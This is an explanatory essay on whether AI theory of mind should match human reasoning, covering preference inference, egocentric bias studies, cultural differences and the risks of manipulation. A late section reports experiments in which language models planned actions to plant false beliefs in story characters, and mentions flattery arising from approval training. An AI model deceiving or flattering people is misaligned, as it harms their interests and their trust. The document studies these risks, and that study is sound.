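If a machine infers mental states the way people do, its answers should stay in line with people's in new situations. Shortcuts may fail there, as when training on ExploreToM made models worse at the Hi-ToM benchmark.

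A machine can sometimes agree with people in new cases without reasoning as they do. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, discuss Maia, a chess program trained on human games. It is designed to play like a person of a given strength, and when several moves are sensible, it predicts the person's choice about half the time. It does this without explicitly representing what the player is thinking. Chess has fixed rules and a huge record of human play, so everyday life is a harder test.

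An AI that inferred mental states by the same process as people would also repeat their mistakes in new situations. This is a reason to want human likeness only where agreeing with people matters more than inferring their mental states correctly.

### Being predictable to people

People who work together can usually foresee how a colleague might misunderstand them. A woman who asks her assistant to "cancel Friday" may realise that he could cancel her lunch as well as her meetings, and add "just the meetings". If the assistant is a program that might also cancel her subscription to a magazine called *Friday*, she is unlikely to think of ruling that out.

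Van der Meulen and colleagues describe two ways to make a system predictable. Users can learn how the particular system works, while the system tells them what it infers they want. Or developers can design it to be like a person, so that users can rely on what they already know about people. The second way is much harder because it requires a thorough understanding of how the brain works. Partial success is also risky, since a system that only seems human encourages expectations it will not meet.

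To be like people, AI systems would often need to make fewer inferences about minds. In one example from Van der Meulen and colleagues, an office worker gets up to open a window because a colleague asked him to. He starts to wonder about her motives only when he notices that she is sitting closer to it. Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend that AI systems likewise follow familiar routines by default and reason about mental states only when something doesn't fit.

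Some evidence suggests that helping people understand an AI agent matters more than giving the agent theory of mind. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and others in which people worked on a real-time task with agents built on language models. Giving the agent theory-of-mind abilities did not significantly affect the team's performance, but improving people's understanding of the agent did. Two-way communication sometimes made performance worse, and participants reported a heavier workload. Yin and colleagues take this as a reason to assess people and AI systems together.

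That seems right for deciding whether to deploy a system, though one experiment on one task can't show that a machine's theory of mind never matters. Testing the model separately is still useful because, if a team does badly, the system's designers need to know whether the machine misjudged the person or the person misjudged the machine.

### What behaviour leaves open

To help people, a machine has to work out what they value, but people do not always act on their values. Suppose Ben's office provides cake and fruit every afternoon. He eats cake when it is on the counter and fruit when the cake is in the cupboard. A colleague might guess that Ben is trying to eat fruit but gives in when he sees cake.

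Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot establish this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and many combinations of p and R produce the same π. All of these fit Ben:

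| What Ben wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Always fruit | Does what he wants, unless he sees cake and gives in |
| Always cake | Does what he wants, but forgets about cake he can't see |
| Cake when it is on the counter, fruit when it isn't | Always does what he wants most |
| Fruit when the cake is on the counter, cake when it isn't | Always does what he wants least |
| Nothing in particular | Eats any cake he sees and otherwise fruit, regardless of what he wants |

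Colleagues might seriously argue about the first two rows. The other three are absurd, but they fit the behaviour just as well. The last row shows that any set of values can fit any behaviour, because the observer can always assume a planner that ignores those values.

Reversing both the planner p and the reward R also leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. Let −p be the planner that responds to R as p would respond to −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R). For every account in which Ben wants fruit, there is another in which he wants to avoid it but acts against that preference, and so makes the same choices.

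Watching Ben for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation. When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Any account that fits must contain enough information to generate Ben's behaviour. The absurd accounts need little more than that, such as a line stating that he wants whatever he does. A believable account must also specify how strongly cake tempts him and which of his choices are lapses. A preference for simplicity would therefore tend to favour the absurd accounts.

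Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that believable accounts are more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. But the reversed accounts are a problem whether or not the conjecture is true. Reversing an account adds almost nothing to its length, so an observer cannot use simplicity to tell whether Ben wants fruit or wants to avoid it.

People nevertheless often agree about what somebody wants and when he has slipped up. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. A machine needs some assumptions of this kind too. Inverse planning allows only for random slips, so each time Ben gives in to the cake, an inverse planner raises the probability that he wanted it.

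Asking Ben what he wants still leaves the listener to decide which of his statements to believe. In one thought experiment, an alien visitor comes from a species that speaks sincerely only in public and under strong emotion. She assumes that humans do the same, and finds plenty of evidence. People praise the powerful in public, mock them in private and then obey them, so their behaviour fits the praise better than the mockery. If somebody takes her aside and calmly explains her mistake, she treats the explanation as politeness. If people stage an emotional public announcement instead, she finds it contrived. She might predict human behaviour very well and still misunderstand what people want.

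Language models have an advantage over the alien because their training text includes novels, advice columns and court reports, in which people say who wanted what and who made a mistake. Developers can also add labelled examples. Such material can teach a model human assumptions without making it reason as people do. The argument from values is therefore a good reason to match people's judgements about wants and mistakes, but a weak one for matching the process behind them.

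### Copying people's mistakes

People often know what somebody else can see but fail to use that knowledge. Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, using 68 participants and a computer version of the director task, in which a director gives instructions but cannot see all the objects. If the director asks for "the large present", she must mean the larger of the two presents she can see, even though the participant can see a third, larger one.

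All the participants heard that the director could not be asking for objects she couldn't see, and one group also heard a worked example. Participants who didn't hear the example chose the object that the director couldn't see 56% of the time, compared with 5% for those who did. One sentence of explanation prevented most of these errors, so the participants evidently had the ability to take the director's perspective but were not using it.

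Some errors of this kind may be reasonable. In an earlier version by Boaz Keysar and colleagues, the director asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette, while only the participant could see a roll of sticky tape. Participants tried to move the wrong object in 30% of such cases. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) repeated the experiment online with the same scripted instructions and found errors in 43% of cases. When directors could choose their own words, the error rate fell to 24%.

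Directors who chose their own words were more precise, as speakers tend to be when they know the listener can see things they can't. A listener who expects such precision has some reason to pick whatever best fits the word "tape", so Hawkins and Goodman attribute part of the error to good reasoning about speakers. Error rates also vary between versions of the task. *Error rate on the director's task* reports egocentric errors on 16% and 10% of trials in two versions that required participants to take the director's perspective. A developer who wanted a model to make human mistakes would have to choose which rate to copy.

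The curse of knowledge is also harder to demonstrate than it first appeared. In a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, Vicki leaves her violin in a blue container. While she is out, Denise moves the violin and rearranges the containers, putting a red one where the blue one was. Participants estimated the chance that Vicki would look first in each container. Those who knew the violin was in the red container put the chance of her looking there first at 34% on average, compared with 23% for those who knew only that Denise had moved it.

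*Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) repeated the 2007 study in seven larger experiments and estimated the effect at 0.20 standard deviations, less than half of the original 0.47. In the largest experiment, the two averages were 22% and 17%. *The unreliability of egocentric bias across self–other and memory–belief distinctions* (Samuel, Legg and colleagues, 2018) found egocentric bias unreliable in another false-belief task for adults. A model trained to show the effect at its 2007 size would be more biased than people are.

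Moral judgements also affect how people infer mental states. People are more likely to think someone acted intentionally if they disapprove of the outcome. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) suggests that we may want to hold machines to a more objective standard, because legal responsibility often depends on intent.

A system can be most useful where it does not share its user's mistakes. Suppose a manager writes "see you in the usual room" to a new employee who has never been to the building. A writing assistant with the manager's curse of knowledge would not flag the message. A more accurate one would point out that the employee doesn't know which room the manager means.

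### Which people to match

The order in which children learn about minds varies between countries. In the order that Henry Wellman and David Liu described, children understand that people can have different beliefs before they understand that people can have different knowledge. Van der Meulen and colleagues cite studies of Iranian and Chinese children who learned about knowledge first. They link the difference to how much a culture values knowledge relative to individual belief. Children with enough social contact eventually acquire all these skills, so the studies show that children reach a similar ability by different routes, not that adults make different inferences.

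Other research suggests that adults' inferences do differ between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Joan Miller's 1984 finding that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. According to van der Meulen and colleagues, people answer false-belief questions faster and more accurately when the characters and objects are familiar from their own culture. A machine that answers questions about an Indian family as Americans would may therefore be matching people who understand that family less well than Indians do.

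Autism raises a similar problem. Psychologists long described autistic people as lacking theory of mind. According to the "double empathy" account, autistic and non-autistic people instead have trouble understanding each other, and both understand members of their own group more easily. Van der Meulen and colleagues add that the reality is more complicated, because people vary widely within both groups.

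If the account is right, some tests may measure how well a person understands non-autistic people in particular. In Attanasio and colleagues' study, autistic adults named the expected emotion in fewer stories than typical adults did. Part of that gap could reflect whose emotions the stories described, though the study did not test this. A model trained on typical adults' answers could score well and still misread an autistic user, as many non-autistic people would.

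People in the same culture also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. So even one person's normative assumptions can change.

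Human likeness is still meaningful, but a developer has to say which people a system should resemble. If the system talks to many kinds of people, an average of everybody's answers may fit few of them well. It would do better to learn how each user thinks.

### Help and manipulation

Being more accurate about people does not make a system safe for them. Street examines what theory of mind in language models could do for value alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values. Most of the benefits come with a related risk:

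| What the system infers | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| What a user wants | It completes the task she meant, even if she described it badly | It acts on a wish that she only mentioned, or helps with a harmful one |
| What she knows | It explains things at the right level | It gives her worse information than an expert would get, or deceives her |
| How she feels | It responds with sympathy | It encourages her to reveal too much or to depend on it |
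| What several people want | It helps them reach a compromise | It helps one of them to exploit the others |

Some harms come from bad inferences. If a user complains about her boss, an assistant might wrongly infer that she wants it to send a resignation letter. Other harms become more likely as inferences improve. A system that accurately infers what a voter wants to hear can please him by never challenging his prejudices, even though he also wants to choose the best candidate for his community. Street notes that training on people's approval may already encourage this kind of flattery.

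Theory of mind doesn't reliably make people kind. Street cites studies in which children who led bullying had better theory of mind than their followers and victims. In simulated negotiations, agents scored higher the more layers of belief they reasoned about, up to five. Most people can't follow more than about five layers, so they might struggle to check the reasoning of a system that can.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models can use actions to give others particular beliefs. They reversed the Sally-Anne task by telling a model what Sally should end up believing, instead of asking what she believes. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. To give Sally a false belief about where her chocolate is, for example, it could send her out and then move the chocolate. Six models attempted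 120 goals in each of five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people divided the same 600 tasks among them, using a click-and-drag display.

GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time on goals that involved a false belief, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 48% of the time. People's success rate was between the two, but not significantly higher than Claude's. The participants had all passed two simple practice tasks, so they were not a random sample.

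People and models both did better when the goal was to produce a true belief. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign because it suggests that models are better at informing than at deceiving. The reassurance is limited because the gap was much smaller for GPT-5 than for most of the other capable models. True beliefs are also easier to produce because the model doesn't have to hide anything, which is unrelated to honesty.

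Tests that only ask questions can miss this ability. In 74 of the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 produced the right beliefs but wrongly answered at least one question about a story with the same outcome. Its success also varied more between settings than people's did. Slater and colleagues take this as a hint that it may not rely on one general ability, but with only 120 tasks per setting, chance could explain much of the variation.

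In these tasks, the researchers assigned the goals and the characters always went where the model sent them. The results therefore show that models could plan a simple deception when instructed, but not that they would choose to deceive anyone or could fool a suspicious person.

A system that knows how to change beliefs also needs a reason to do so only for people's benefit. Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, proposes making kindness part of what a model is trained to pursue. At each step, the model would choose the action that maximises

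Σⱼ E[Rⱼ(0) + γRⱼ(1) + γ²Rⱼ(2) + …]

Rⱼ(k) is how good things are for person j after k steps, E is the expected value, and the sum covers everyone the model knows of. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later effects count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and praising a user's bad business plan raises her R by 1 now but lowers it by 5 two steps later. The total is 1 − 0.81 × 5 = −3.05, so a kind model would not praise the plan.

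To estimate these values, the model would put itself in the other person's position. In a conversation, it would swap the speakers' names and predict how it would respond as the other person. Hewson assumes that people's rewards and ways of acting resemble the model's own. This assumption could mislead a machine that is unlike people, as could Cuzzolin's suggestion that a machine start by simulating them. The proposal also leaves open how to infer people's rewards, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be done from behaviour alone. Hewson reports no experiments and acknowledges that others could use the same abilities for manipulation.

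Even recognising manipulation requires a view of what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system manipulates or overrides someone when it pushes him into situations where he acts badly by his own reward function. Suppose a program running Ben's canteen learns to leave the cake on the counter, and Ben eats it. His behaviour is the same whether he wants fruit and the program is exploiting a weakness, or he wants cake but forgets about it and the program is helping him.

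### Different targets for different uses

A scientific model of people should match their process, at least at the algorithmic level, because its purpose is to explain how they reach their answers. Doing better than people would count against it. It should also respond to changes in the instructions as people do. In the director task, for example, it should make many egocentric errors after the standard instructions and few after the worked example. A model with a fixed error rate would fit people's results in only one of these conditions.

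A simulated research participant should mainly reproduce people's answers, including how often they disagree and make mistakes. A program like Maia can be good enough if it predicts what a given group will do, but its predictions must be close. In Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's largest experiment, the curse of knowledge changed the average estimate by less than six percentage points, so simulation errors of that size could hide the effect or produce a false one. To use simulated participants in conditions where nobody has tested people, researchers also need evidence that the simulation reaches its answers as people do, or they need to check some of the results with real participants.

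An assistant should above all be right about what its user thinks and wants. It needs human assumptions to distinguish what she wants from what she does by mistake, but it does not need human egocentrism. Because her behaviour does not fully reveal her values, it should ask before acting on an uncertain inference, especially if the action is hard to undo. It should also tell her what it has inferred, so that she can correct it without guessing how it works. Developers should test it with the people who will use it, and check whether it leaves them better informed and closer to their goals, as well as whether they are pleased with it.

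A tutor also needs to be accurate about how a pupil thinks, as well as what she believes. Suppose a pupil works out 34 × 27 and gets 306. She has multiplied 34 by 7 to get 238 and by 2 to get 68, and added them, forgetting that the 2 stands for 20. A tutor that can reconstruct these steps can show her where the missing zero belongs, instead of only telling her that the answer should be 918. The tutor therefore needs a good model of the pupil's process, though its own process need not resemble a human teacher's. Sharing a teacher's curse of knowledge would be a handicap, because the zero would seem too obvious to mention.
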